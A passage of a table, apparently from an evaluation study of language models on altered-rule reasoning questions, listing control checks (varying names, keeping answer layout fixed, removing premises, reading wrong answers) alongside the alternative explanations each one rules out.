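| Ask an easy question whose answer differs under the altered rules. | The model ignored the new rules. |
| Ask once for what follows from the premises and once for what is true. | The model misunderstood which answer was wanted. |
| Repeat the test with several sets and types of names. | One set of strings was unusually confusing. |
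| Keep the layout and the order of the answer options the same. | The format caused the fall. |
| Test with no aids, with written steps, and with written steps and code. | Counting or keeping track of details was the difficulty. |
| Delete the premises, and separately train a simple classifier on the questions. | High scores came from recall or from shortcuts. |
| Read a sample of the wrong answers. | The scoring rejected reasonable answers. |
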